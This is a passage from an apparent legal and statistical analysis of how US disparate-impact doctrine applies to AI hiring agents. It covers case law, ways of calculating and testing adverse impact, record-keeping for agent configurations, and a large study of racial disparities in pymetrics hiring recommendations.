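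The justices split over what a plaintiff has to prove. Justice O'Connor, writing for four of them, said the plaintiff must isolate the specific practice behind the disparity. She conceded that this could be harder with subjective criteria than with a test. A year later, in *Wards Cove*, a majority adopted her rule. The cannery workers had blamed nepotism, separate hiring channels, rehire preferences and subjective decisions, but had offered one set of figures for all of them. The Court required them to show that each practice had a significant disparate impact. The majority reasoned that an employer is not liable merely because its workforce is unbalanced, just as *Teal* had held that a balanced workforce does not clear an employer.

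The majority expected the objection that this burden is too heavy. It answered that plaintiffs can get the employer's records in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence. It also pointed to the record-keeping rules in the Uniform Guidelines, which require employers to keep figures for the individual components of a procedure where selection rates differ significantly. This second answer will no longer apply if the EEOC withdraws the rules.

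In 1991 Congress kept the burden but added an exception, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995). A plaintiff who proves that the elements of an employer's decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis" may challenge the process as one practice. An employer that proves a practice did not cause the disparity need not justify it.

Testing each hiring rule separately can miss much of the rules' combined effect. Suppose an agent rejects applicants who lack a forklift licence and applicants who have a gap in their employment. It rejects 40 women, 10 only for the licence, 10 only for the gap and 20 for both. Dropping either rule alone would let through 10 women, so each rule seems to explain only a quarter of the rejections. Dropping both would let through all 40. In *Deconstructing Disparate Impact*, Paetzold and Willborn call the use of two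 or more screens "concurrence" and show how it complicates proof of causation. An agent that weighs a dozen considerations in a paragraph of prose creates this problem with nearly every application.

*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* dealt with variation between managers. Wal-Mart left pay and promotion decisions largely to local managers, and women who worked there wanted to bring some 1.5 million claims over those decisions as a single class action. The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) refused to certify the class, because a policy of local discretion was "just the opposite of a uniform employment practice". One manager might reward performance, another might rely on aptitude scores that disadvantage a group, and a third might discriminate on purpose. Proof against one would prove nothing about the others, and a disparity across a region did not establish a disparity in any particular store. By contrast, the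 Court said, an employer that gives everyone the same biased test can face a class action. However, *Dukes* applied the rules on class actions, and the Court repeated that discretion can be the basis of a disparate-impact claim in appropriate cases.

### Treating an agent like a human decision-maker

These cases give a rejected applicant a fairly direct argument that, because *Watson* covers a supervisor who judges people by unstated criteria, it should also cover software that does the same. A federal court reasoned similarly in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a vendor of screening software. According to Creel and Rynarzewska's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, the court refused to distinguish human from software decision-makers because doing so would gut discrimination law. But the court was considering whether a vendor can be liable as the employers'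 legal agent, and it did not have to decide which part of the software was the practice. The case was still in discovery when Creel and Rynarzewska wrote. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* also treats the existing doctrine as essential protection against discriminatory AI.

Kim and Eisler (2026) go further, arguing in *Stanford Law Review Online* that an algorithm is readily identifiable as a particular practice because it is a single process, whereas human judgement mixes cognition, culture and bias. This is persuasive for a fixed scoring model such as those of pymetrics, because an auditor can identify exactly which model produced a result. It is only partly right for an agent. An auditor can give an agent the same file twice with one detail changed, which doesn't work with a supervisor who remembers the first reading.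 But the qualities an agent favours depend on much besides the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a study of racial bias in résumé screening, found that the size and direction of the bias depended on the model, when it was trained and the prompt, and that the bias reversed direction between model generations.

The concern about evasion in *Watson* is the best reason to apply the doctrine to agents anyway. If every new wording created a new practice, an employer could escape disparate-impact claims by letting managers write their own instructions to the agent. Too few applicants would fall under any one wording for plaintiffs to prove a disparity statistically. A court that followed *Watson* could treat the decision to give managers that discretion as a practice in itself. After *Dukes*, plaintiffs would struggle to bring such a claim as a company-wide class action unless the managers'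 instructions had something in common.

### Whether shifting criteria leave anything to isolate

An employer can reply that its agent has no stable criteria to challenge. The agent might mark down an employment gap in one run, then ignore the gap and reward a certificate in the next. The employer would argue that a plaintiff therefore cannot identify which criterion led to women being rejected. Workday has made a related argument, that its customers configure its tool differently. The Office of Legal Counsel, whose June 2026 opinion demands strict proof of causation, gives a practical reason for requiring plaintiffs to name a practice, which is that an employer cannot show a practice was necessary without knowing which one is being challenged.

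*The Bigotry of the Future*, a *CUNY Law Review* article critical of hiring software, argues that complexity and trade secrecy make the mechanisms of bias nearly impossible to prove. It objects that this shields disparate impact from legal inquiry.

Title VII does not require a plaintiff to prove the mechanism, though. In *Teal* the Court counted how many people passed the exam and did not ask which questions the Black candidates had got wrong. Similarly, a plaintiff can show that one configuration advanced 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of comparable women without explaining what happened inside the model. *PopResume* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in résumé screeners, rightly warns that a disparity alone does not show whether it comes from a qualification the job requires or from a stand-in for race. But much of that dispute concerns business necessity, which the employer must prove.

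The argument also fails to distinguish random variation from changes to the procedure itself, such as a manager rewriting the instructions. An employer that picked one of five criteria at random for every vacancy would still have a practice, the random selection, and an auditor could estimate its effect over many vacancies. The same is true of a configuration whose output varies at random.

The 1991 exception fits random variation much better than changes made by people. If an agent reads a résumé, writes notes and compares candidates in one continuous process, a plaintiff can plausibly argue that the elements are inseparable. But instructions from two managers are hardly elements of a single decision-making process.

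Even for a single configuration, the employer can argue that the elements are separable. Instructions are text, so anyone with access can delete the sentence about employment gaps and run the files again. If the disparity disappears, the elements were separable. An employer would be unwise to rely on this argument, because the same experiment would identify the specific practice the plaintiff needs. Her main difficulty is that she can't run the experiment without the employer's instructions and files.

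### Proposals for new duties

Alcorn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making in Employment*, argues that disparate impact is indispensable but will become increasingly inadequate unless the law adapts. He says that Title VII doctrine developed around paper tests and that opaque algorithms make causation harder to prove. Legal scholars had criticized the doctrine before hiring agents existed. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, warned that courts might accept a model as job-related merely because it predicted the outcome the employer had chosen. Pauline Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, argued that Title VII's ban on classifying workers in harmful ways could reach biased algorithms directly, without a mechanical application of the rules for tests. Both works concerned models that employers train on data about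 workers, so neither addresses criteria that a manager can change by writing a sentence.

For agents, lawmakers could require employers to fix a configuration before hiring begins, to log what the agent did, or to monitor selection rates continuously. Logs would help a plaintiff most, because she could use them to identify a practice. Fixing the configuration would keep test results valid for longer. Continuous monitoring would catch unnoticed changes, such as a silent model update, but only after some applicants had been affected. Under any of these requirements, a court would still have to decide whether forty managers who each gave the agent different instructions had one practice or forty, but the parties could calculate the figures either way.

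New duties would also burden applicants, because those who fear discrimination would have to tell the employer which group they belong to. *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability*, an article in the *University of Colorado Law Review*, argues that auditors can examine outcomes only if applicants disclose private information and agree to let it be kept.

California's four-year record rule and the EU's future logging duty are steps toward better record-keeping, while the EEOC is moving in the opposite direction. Existing doctrine seems adequate where an agent has handled many applicants under one recorded configuration. It works badly where managers write their own instructions and nobody keeps them, and a logging duty would help most there.

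### Choosing the unit of testing

A vendor or an outside researcher often tests the base model, meaning the language model without any employer's instructions, because it is the only part they can access. One test can serve thousands of employers and may expose a model that penalises certain names across many different prompts. Such a test could also matter in a suit against a vendor. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and sued Workday instead of the employers. A plaintiff in his position needs to show something that all those employers' systems had in common. But no employer hires with the base model alone, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives little reason to expect that a model will behave the same way under a manager's instructions as under a researcher's.

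The configuration is a better default. It is what applicants faced, the employer chose it and can change it, and it is specific enough to satisfy *Wards Cove*. However, an employer may have hundreds of configurations, and dividing the data among them leaves each test with less statistical power.

*Teal* is the main reason to test each step as well. Shippen (2026), in *Adverse Impact Analysis in Applicant Flow*, notes that AI tools add decision points between application and hiring, such as qualification screens, interview scoring and candidate ranking. If one of these steps removes people, a disparity at that step can support a claim even if later steps offset it.

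Testing only the steps would miss disparities that accumulate. Suppose women pass an agent's screen at 90 per cent of the men's rate, get through its follow-up questions at 90 per cent of the men's rate, and then reach the shortlist at 90 per cent of the men's rate. No step falls below four-fifths, but over the whole process

impact ratio = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73.

Testing the whole process up to the shortlist detects this. It is also the only test available when the agent does everything in one pass and leaves no intermediate results to count. The plaintiff would then have to rely on the 1991 exception or persuade the court that the single pass is one practice.

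It makes sense for most employers to test one configuration at a time and calculate selection rates at every step that removes applicants, and again at the shortlist. Testing the base model is useful earlier, when the employer is choosing between products.

### Two managers and one agent

Ortiz and Lund each manage a warehouse for the same company and use the same agent and job description to hire supervisors. Both tell the agent to look for people who have led a team. Ortiz also asks for unbroken recent employment, while Lund tells the agent to ignore employment gaps of up to three years. Over a year, each receives 400 applications, 250 from men and 150 from women, and the agent decides who gets a phone interview.

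Under Ortiz's instructions, the agent advances 75 men and 27 women, or 30 per cent of the men and 18 per cent of the women, for an impact ratio of 0.60. Under Lund's, it advances 75 men and 48 women, or 30 and 32 per cent, so women do slightly better. If the company combines the two sets of results, the agent has advanced 150 of 500 men and 75 of 300 women. Those rates are 30 and 25 per cent, and the ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule.

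The company would prefer the combined figure and could describe its practice as "using the agent to hire supervisors". A woman whom the agent rejected at Ortiz's warehouse would point to the 0.60, and she has the better argument. *Teal* concerned steps in one process rather than two managers, but its reasoning also applies here, so good results for women under Lund's instructions do not make up for bad results for women under Ortiz's. *Dukes* supports her too, since the Court refused to infer what happened in one store from regional totals. The same reasoning would make it hard for her to represent Lund's applicants.

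She still has to show that the instructions caused the disparity. Perhaps the women who applied to Ortiz had led fewer teams. The company's records allow a direct check, because an auditor can run each manager's applicants through the agent again under the other manager's instructions. The results might look like this, with the women's selection rate divided by the men's in each case:

| Applicants | Ortiz's instructions | Lund's instructions |
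|---|---|---|
| Ortiz's 400 | 18% ÷ 30% = 0.60 | 30% ÷ 30% = 1.00 |
| Lund's 400 | 20% ÷ 30% = 0.67 | 32% ÷ 30% = 1.07 |

Changing the instructions moves the ratio by 0.40 for either set of applicants, while exchanging the applicants moves it by only 0.07. The instructions therefore explain nearly all of the difference between the warehouses. The sentence about employment gaps is probably the cause, since the two sets of instructions are otherwise identical. The plaintiff has now identified the particular practice she is challenging, and the company must show that unbroken employment matters for a warehouse supervisor.

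If Ortiz's applicants had produced a ratio near 0.60 under both sets of instructions, the company could have used the same table to argue that her wording did not cause the disparity. The next places to look would be the applicants' qualifications, or the model and any instructions the two managers shared. In practice, an auditor would repeat each run several times to average out chance variation.

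### What to freeze and what to log

The comparison works only if the company can reconstruct both configurations. If it had kept only the names of the people the agent advanced, it could calculate the ratios for each warehouse but not determine what produced them. The company can keep some parts of a configuration fixed throughout a round of hiring, but others will change whatever it does, so it needs to record those.

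| Part of the process | What to do | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and randomness settings | Freeze | An update can change the results while the instructions stay the same |
| Standing instructions from vendor and employer | Freeze | They affect every manager's applicants |
| Job description and manager's instructions | Freeze for each vacancy if possible; log every change with its time | A remark made halfway through can change the criteria for later applicants |
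| Criteria the agent writes for itself | Fix once per vacancy, or log each version | They may include requirements that nobody asked for |
| Tools, such as search and email | Freeze the set of tools; log what they return | An auditor cannot recreate last spring's search results or an applicant's reply |
| Order and grouping of applications | Log | An applicant's place can depend on who else is in the batch |
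| The agent's notes, scores and rankings | Log | A rerun may not reproduce them |
| Each applicant's outcome at each step | Log, including files the agent never opened | Selection rates need the full count |
| Changes people make to the shortlist | Log with reasons | They separate the agent's effect from the recruiter's |

The employer should use the dated version of the model, since a vendor may replace the model without changing the product's name. It should also keep the agent's outputs, even if it expects to rerun the files later, because model makers eventually retire old versions. It should store applicants' race and sex in a separate file that the agent cannot read.

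Lawyers already recommend that employers keep some of these records for their own protection. Creel and Rynarzewska advise employers to know which tools act at which stage and whether anyone has independently tested them. JD Supra's *Employment Law Update* recommends logs of human oversight and overrides. Neither list would be enough to reconstruct what Ortiz's agent did, because both lists omit her instructions and the model version.

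Freezing part of a configuration means committing not to change it without testing again, and an employer that did this for every small edit would never finish testing. To decide which changes need a new test, the employer can keep a few hundred past applications and run them again whenever something changes. Suppose the old configuration's selections differ by about 5 per cent from one run to the next. If the new configuration's selections differ from the old one's by a similar amount, and the differences don't fall mainly on one group, the earlier test probably still describes the procedure fairly. If a fifth of the selections change, the employer has a new procedure and should start a new count.

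## Calculating adverse impact from real applicants

An employer that has run one configuration for long enough and logged each applicant's outcome can calculate its impact ratios in a few minutes. Most of the work is in earlier decisions, such as whom to count as an applicant, how to treat people who did not state their race or sex, and which jobs to combine. Any of these decisions can move a ratio across the 0.8 threshold.

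### Defining the pool and the selection

In the simplest case, the pool is everyone who applied for the job while the configuration was in use, including people whose files the agent never opened. A selection is the agent's decision to pass someone on to the next stage. At Ortiz's warehouse, 250 men and 150 women applied, and the agent put forward 75 men and 27 women for phone interviews. The employer should set both definitions before it sees any results, because an analyst who can choose afterwards between "shortlisted", "contacted" and "interviewed" will be tempted to pick whichever makes the results look best.

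An employer's actions before anyone applies can distort the ratio. The EEOC (2024) accepts that a low ratio may not show adverse impact if special recruiting brought in an atypical group of women or minority applicants. It also accepts that there may be adverse impact even when the ratio is above 0.8, if the employer discouraged one group from applying. An agent that writes job advertisements and invites people to apply could distort the ratio in either direction.

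The pool is much harder to define when the agent finds candidates itself. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, met this problem at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose staff search a commercial database for people to suggest to employers. The agency had records of about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from 2017 to 2022, but no record of whom the searches had left out. Galdón-Clavell therefore compared the people in the records with Barcelona's labour force. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 per cent of the labour force but did not appear in the records at all. This kind of comparison cannot show whether they never registered, the searches excluded them, or someone cut them from the data.

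An employer can do better by logging every profile that the agent's searches return, then treating those profiles as the pool and the people the agent contacts as the selections. If the agent searches the employer's own past applicants, the pool is already known, and Shippen recommends testing this "invitation" step like any other. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces Local Law 144, confirms in its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law does not require testing this step.

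### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

Employers usually learn applicants' race and sex from a voluntary form, which many people leave blank. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits published under Local Law 144. In 83 per cent of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

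Most auditors simply leave these people out. That is harmless if women who skip the question fare about as well as women who answer it, and likewise for every other group, but nobody can check this from the form. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far off a published ratio could be. They assumed that every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question, and that the agent or scoring tool had selected either none of them or all of them:

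lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

If another 40 people had applied to Ortiz without stating their sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27 of 190, if none of the 40 were selected, to 67 of 190, if all were. With the men's rate at 30 per cent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.47 to 1.18. On this deliberately extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues instead divided the unknown applicants in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

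An employer can narrow the range because it knows what the agent decided about each unknown applicant. If the agent advanced 10 of the 40, the best case for the employer is that those 10 were women and the 30 it rejected were men. The rates would be 37 of 160 for women and 75 of 280 for men, a ratio of 0.86. If the 10 were men and the 30 were women, the ratio would be 0.46. The result is still uncertain, but the employer knows that the agent advanced women at a lower rate than men, whatever the missing answers were.

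Statisticians can also estimate race from surnames and neighbourhoods. These estimates put some people in the wrong group, which usually moves the ratio towards 1 and makes a disparity look smaller. DCWP does not allow inferred data in a Local Law 144 audit, so an employer in the city can use such estimates only for its own checks. Collecting no data offers an employer little protection, because under the Guidelines federal agencies may infer adverse impact from missing records if the employer also has fewer workers from a group than the labour market would suggest.

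*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes that auditors disclose nine items, all of which they could produce from data they already hold. One is how much a rate changes between random runs when no group labels are missing. Without this figure, readers could mistake random variation for an effect of the missing data. This is a particular risk with agents because their selections vary from run to run.

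### Choosing the comparison group

Auditors do not all apply the simple formula for the impact ratio in the same way. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires them to calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Each group's selection rate must be divided by that of the most selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 per cent of the audits, generally because auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

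The group with the highest selection rate may be tiny. In one of DCWP's worked examples, a group of 16 Hispanic men and a group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men share the top rate of 75 per cent. A different decision about one of the four would have changed that group's rate by 25 percentage points. Using the highest of many rates as the comparison also exaggerates disparities, because the top group's rate is often high partly by chance. Employers can limit both problems by comparing with the highest-rate group of reasonable size and stating which group they used.

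Small groups cause similar problems when they are the disadvantaged ones. In DCWP's other example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The city lets auditors skip the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) argues that this can remove the people most exposed to algorithmic bias. The auditor must still publish the excluded group's numbers and rate, so readers can work out the ratio, although they could learn little from one based on 17 people.

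### Whether chance could explain the difference

An agent that treats men and women alike will still select them at slightly different rates in any one batch. The usual check is the two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between two rates by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for both groups together. At Ortiz's warehouse the rates are 0.30 and 0.18, and p is 102 of 400, or 0.255. The expected variation comes to 0.045, so

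z = 0.12 ÷ 0.045 = 2.7.

By convention, a z of 1.96 or more is statistically significant. If the agent treated both groups alike, chance would produce a difference that large, in either direction, only about 5 per cent of the time. The p-value is the probability that chance would, in that case, produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. For Ortiz it is a little under 1 per cent, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

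A smaller employer could see a similar ratio and learn almost nothing from it. If an agent advances 7 of 20 women and 10 of 20 men, the impact ratio is 0.70 but z is only about 1.0. With numbers this small, analysts generally prefer Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely each possible split of the 17 selections between women and men would be by chance, then adds up the probabilities of the splits at least as unlikely as the actual one. The p-value is 0.52, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about half the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably consistent with the data, runs from 0.33 to 1.47, so the agent might be heavily favouring either men or women.

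Another reason Fisher's test suits shortlists is that it treats the total number of selections as fixed, which it is when a recruiter asks for ten names. For the shortlist of seven men out of 250 and three women out of 150, the p-value is about 0.75.

The four-fifths rule doesn't account for any of this. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tested language-model agents on 24 invented profiles, found that one of 34 ratios was below 0.8 and warned that the rule is easily triggered with so few cases. With very large samples, the rule can miss a difference that is unlikely to be chance. In Barcelona, staff shortlisted women for the best-paid vacancies at a rate of 6.74 per cent and men at 8.12 per cent. The ratio of 0.83 passes the four-fifths rule, but with so many records a gap of that size is very unlikely to be chance. Under the Guidelines, a difference that passes the rule can still count as adverse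 impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. An employer should therefore report the ratio, the interval around it and the number of people in each group.

### How many applicants a test needs

Before relying on a clean result, an employer should ask whether its test could have found a problem. The standard calculation gives the number of applicants needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given difference at the usual significance level:

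n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. If the agent advances half of the men and 40 per cent of the women, a ratio of exactly 0.8, the employer needs about 390 applicants of each sex. If it advances 10 per cent of the men and 8 per cent of the women, the ratio is the same but the employer needs about 3,200 of each. The gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to two, and a smaller gap is harder to tell from noise.

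Agents that shortlist few applicants are therefore the hardest to test. If 250 men and 150 women apply for each warehouse job, and the agent shortlists 2.5 per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women, the employer would have to fill about 75 vacancies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the disparity. Few employers will fill 75 similar vacancies before someone changes the model or the instructions. They can get an answer sooner by also testing an earlier step that more applicants pass, such as the agent's first sort into plausible and implausible candidates. Running the agent repeatedly on the same applicants does not solve the problem, because it shows how consistent the agent is but adds no new applicants.

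### Combining jobs and separating them

The need for large numbers is a strong reason to combine jobs, but doing so can hide disparities, as it did with Ortiz's and Lund's warehouses. The following figures show a more extreme case, in which an agent screens for two jobs.

| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.40 |
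| B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs show a disparity that disappears when their figures are combined. The ratio is 0.60 for Black applicants in job B and 0.71 for White applicants in job A. In each case z is about 4.1, so chance is not a credible explanation.

In Barcelona, the overall hiring figure also hid gaps within some types of job. Women were 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by salary and hours, women's shortlisting ratio was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs. The data did not include qualifications or experience, so we cannot tell whether the software, the staff or the candidates' backgrounds produced these gaps.

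Combining data from several jobs can also create a disparity that exists in none of them. For example, an agent might advance 10 per cent of applicants for job C and 50 per cent of applicants for job D, regardless of sex. If 300 women and 100 men apply for C, and 100 women and 300 men apply for D, the agent advances 80 of 400 women and 160 of 400 men. The ratio of the women's combined selection rate to the men's is 0.50, only because most women applied for C and most men applied for D.

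Testing each job separately avoids these errors but misses real effects. An employer might fill ten similar vacancies, with the agent advancing 7 of 20 women and 10 of 20 men each time. The difference is not close to statistically significant for any single vacancy. Across all ten, the agent advances 70 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men. The ratio of selection rates is still 0.70, but z is now about 3.0.

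The Mantel–Haenszel test combines results across jobs but compares applicants only within each job. For each job, the analyst calculates how many women the agent would have advanced on average if sex made no difference, and subtracts this from the number it did advance. In each of the ten vacancies, half of the 40 applicants were women and the agent advanced 17 people, so the expected number of women is 8.5 and the shortfall is 1.5. Over ten vacancies the shortfall is 15, which again gives a z of about 3.0. For jobs C and D the shortfall is zero, so the false disparity disappears. But the test also gives zero for jobs A and B, where a surplus of 20 women in one job cancels a shortfall of 20 in the other, so an employer also needs to check each job separately.

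### Testing many jobs at once

Testing each job separately produces false alarms. An employer that tests 100 jobs at the 5% level should expect about five significant results even if the agent treats everyone alike in all of them. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a common remedy, limits the expected share of false alarms among the jobs it flags.

The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with its own threshold. With five jobs, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.30, the third is the last to fall below its threshold, so the analyst flags the first three jobs. Without the correction, the analyst would flag four. The stricter Bonferroni method uses a threshold of 0.01 for every job and would flag only one.

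An employer that tests all its jobs for adverse impact should correct for multiple comparisons, or it will waste effort investigating differences that arose by chance. A woman who applied for one job and tests only that job doesn't need the correction, because she has made a single comparison.

### Scores, rankings and written comments

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the recruiter, so they have no selection rate of their own. For these tools, New York City requires a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. DCWP gives the example of a tool that scores "culture fit". Of 92 men, 54.3 per cent score above the median, compared with 44.7 per cent of 76 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

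An auditor can use the median without knowing how employers use the scores, but the result can miss disparities among the applicants they select. Suppose there are 200 men and 200 women, with 100 of each above the median. The scoring rates are equal and the ratio is 1.0. If the recruiter interviews only the top 40, and these are 30 men and 10 women, the selection rates are 15 and 5 per cent and the ratio is 0.33. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), written by staff at the auditing company Holistic AI, compares the median measure with one based on average scores from an earlier draft of the rules. Both can miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores, and both underestimated bias in theoretical examples and in real recruitment data. Gerchick and colleagues also consider the median unrealistic, because employers set their own cut-offs, and recommend measuring disparities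 across the whole range.

Language models tend to give round numbers, so a third of the applicants might all score 7 out of 10. If 7 is the median, none of them counts as scoring above it, and the scoring rate reflects only the smaller group who scored higher. The auditor should therefore calculate the ratio a second time, at the cut-off recruiters actually used. An agent may also score more generously for one vacancy than for another, so the auditor should take the median within each vacancy.

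An employer can test rankings in much the same way. If recruiters usually call the first ten people on the list, the employer can count those ten as selected, then repeat the calculation for the top five and the top 20 in case recruiters stop earlier or read further. A rank-sum test, which checks whether one group tends to rank lower than another, uses the whole ranking and needs no cut-off.

Before the agent's written comments can be counted, they have to be sorted into categories. Two people who do not know the applicants' race or sex can do this using a written rule, such as whether the agent mentions an employment gap as a drawback. The employer should compare both the share of each group that the agent criticised and the share it did not, because the second comparison can make a large difference look harmless, as in the EEOC's example of the arrest-record ban. The employer should also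 check whether recruiters are less likely to call applicants the agent criticised. If they are, the comments are influencing selection even where the agent rejects nobody.

### The pymetrics study

Bommasani, Bana and their co-authors applied most of these methods to the largest set of real hiring recommendations that independent researchers have obtained. The records, from the game-based assessment vendor pymetrics, covered 156 employers and 1,746 positions, with an average of 2,404 applications per position.

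Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the data. The models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar pooled analysis and found nothing that would prompt legal scrutiny.

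They then tested each position separately, because the Guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. They included a position only if at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and they counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 met both conditions, and 82 (10.62 per cent) remained after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions remained.

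These positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87 per cent of all the applications that Black applicants submitted, and 30.70 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. They received 14.74 per cent of the applications that Asian applicants submitted, and 18.53 per cent of Asian applicants applied to at least one. The 26 and 15 per cent in Stanford HAI's summary are shares of applications, although the summary describes them as shares of applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group in each of these positions, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

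Disparities by sex alone were rare, with only 17 positions showing adverse impact against women. But 44 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women as a group, which separate tests by race and by sex would not have detected.

Grouping similar jobs hid adverse impact nearly as much as pooling all positions did. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions into broad occupations, such as management or sales, the ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

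Missing data is the main statistical weakness. About 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues did not estimate the missing answers. They expect that they undercounted the adverse impact, because they could not test positions with too few applicants of known race or count affected people who had not stated their race. This is reasonable for the number of people affected. It is less clear that they undercounted the share of positions with adverse impact, since it may have been more or less common in the untested positions than in the tested ones.

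The study also applies a US standard to a worldwide pool. Only 16 per cent of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave none. The study does not show that any employer broke the law, because Bommasani and colleagues had no information on how well applicants would have done the jobs, whether the models predicted performance, or whether a fairer model was available. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026), who reported on the study in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

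### The clash with New York City's guidance

Local Law 144 permits the kind of pooling that concealed these results. In DCWP's worked example, a vendor gathers data from several employers and an auditor calculates one set of ratios from all of it. Under the department's guidance, the employers need not have used the tool to fill the same type of position. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring every position separately and acknowledge that this may contradict the city's guidance.

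An employer can follow both, because DCWP treats its calculations as a minimum and lets auditors add others. Pooling is also useful because many employers have too few applicants for a test based only on their own data. But readers of a published audit cannot separate the pooled data, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer. An auditor could keep the pooled figures and also publish how many positions were tested and how many showed adverse impact, so that pooling does not hide adverse impact in individual positions.

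Pooling across employers is even riskier for agents. A scoring vendor at least uses the same method to build each customer's model, but two employers using the same agent may have given it instructions as different as Ortiz's and Lund's.

### Rejection by many employers at once

The pymetrics records followed individual applicants across companies, so they can show whether the same people are being turned away everywhere, which an impact ratio for one employer cannot. The share of people who received no recommendations was 10 per cent among those who applied to four positions and 4 per cent among those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues compared these figures with the rates expected if the decisions for each position were independent, and found that the real rate was higher at every number of applications. As a rough guide, if 42 per cent of applicants to every position were rejected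 at random, only about 3 per cent of people who applied to four would be rejected from all of them.

Repeated rejections occurred partly because forty-two models each served more than one company, so a rejection by one company guaranteed a rejection by another that used the same model. More often, the companies used different models that relied on the same stored game results.

Bommasani and colleagues examined whether rejected applicants could have succeeded elsewhere, using the results for 939 past applicants whom pymetrics had assessed with 495 models. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the researchers restricted each person to the kinds of position that similar applicants had tried, applicants would have needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions had been independent,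 ten applications would have been enough.

The researchers compared the pymetrics data with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment matched the pattern for independent decisions, so the researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may come from relying on one vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. A weak candidate might be rejected by ten companies even if ten unconnected recruiters made the decisions. The 4 per cent figure is also based on only the 522 applicants who applied to exactly ten positions. The shared models and shared game results are firmer evidence that a single vendor can link the decisions of separate employers.

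### What carries over to agents

All of these results come from fixed models that pymetrics used between 2018 and 2022 to score games, not résumés. The 10.62 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a hiring agent disadvantages Black applicants. Nobody has published a comparable study of agents in use.

The lesson about pooling also applies to agents because it follows from arithmetic, whatever the software. The required sample sizes are the same too, but they are harder to reach with an agent. A typical pymetrics position had thousands of applications judged by one unchanging model, while an agent's configuration may last for only a few hundred applications. The z-test also assumes that each applicant's result is independent of the others', which was true of pymetrics scores. If an agent picks up a preference halfway through a batch and applies it to every later applicant,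 the results in that batch are linked and the test will overstate the evidence. With enough vacancies, an analyst can account for this by measuring how much the gap between groups varies from one vacancy to the next.

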